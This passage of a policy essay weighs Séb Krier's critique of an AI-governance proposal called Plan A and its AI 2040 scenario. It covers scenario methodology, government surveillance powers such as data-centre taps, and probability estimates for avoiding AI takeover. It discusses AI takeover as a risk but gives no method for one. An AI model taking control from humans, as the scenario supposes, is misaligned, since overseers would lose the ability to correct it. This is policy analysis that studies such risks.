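Séb Krier agrees with Pethokoukis about growth, but his main objection is broader. In passages quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, he argues that such scenarios pile up disputed assumptions "like a highly leveraged bet" and are then used to recommend drastic policies. He also thinks that their detail makes them seem more coherent than they are, and that telling them as stories mixes up what is true, what will happen and what ought to happen.

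The writers conceded part of this. They wished they had separated description from recommendation more clearly, and called the problem inherent to the format. For example, Richard Ngo, whom the group paid to criticise its drafts, points out that when humanity hands control to AIs in 2040, readers can't tell whether the writers want this to happen so soon or merely think nothing slower is feasible.

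AI 2040 says it isn't easy to write a coherent scenario that favours a chosen outcome, because its writers' own ideas often turned out to conflict with other parts of the plan. That is some evidence of discipline, but coherence can't establish that the 72% figure is right.

Krier also fears what governments could do with the tools Plan A gives them, such as taps on data-centre networks. He thinks the plan is better designed to catch countries that break the deal than to stop officials from abusing it. The writers answered that an American president can already commandeer AI companies or block their models, and that the taps would let the public and foreign governments see what Washington can see now. A reader replied that a president who tries either today suffers politically and may lose in court. That seems right, and it means Plan A would make some powers easier to use even if it created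 few new ones.

Krier prefers trial and error. The writers say Plan A allows more of it by giving people an extra decade to experiment before superintelligence. Readers pointed out that the plan also makes some very large commitments at the start. The writers later softened the tone of their reply and withdrew two of their claims that Krier had misrepresented them.

Much of the disagreement is about what happens without the plan. Krier doubts that superintelligence will be a single entity with drives of its own, and he likes Drexler's alternative. If he is right, the chance of avoiding takeover in a race might be 90% instead of 25%. Even if Plan A raised that to 95%, each percentage point of added probability that Plan A happens would raise the chance of avoiding takeover by only 0.05 points, about a tenth of Lifland's figure, and Plan A's drawbacks could easily outweigh its benefits.

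The other possibility is that superintelligence isn't coming soon. Mowshowitz, who thinks it probably is, says that anyone who disagrees should absolutely not want Plan A. This is too strong for someone who is merely doubtful. Suppose Plan A adds 3 percentage points to the risk of a lasting dictatorship whatever happens with AI. Suppose it also reduces the risk of takeover by 47 points if superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon, and by nothing if it wouldn't. If the two disasters are equally bad, the plan is worth it when the chance of early superintelligence is above 3 ÷ 47, or about 6%. If the reduction is only 23 points, as in the example of careful and careless governments, the threshold rises to 13%.
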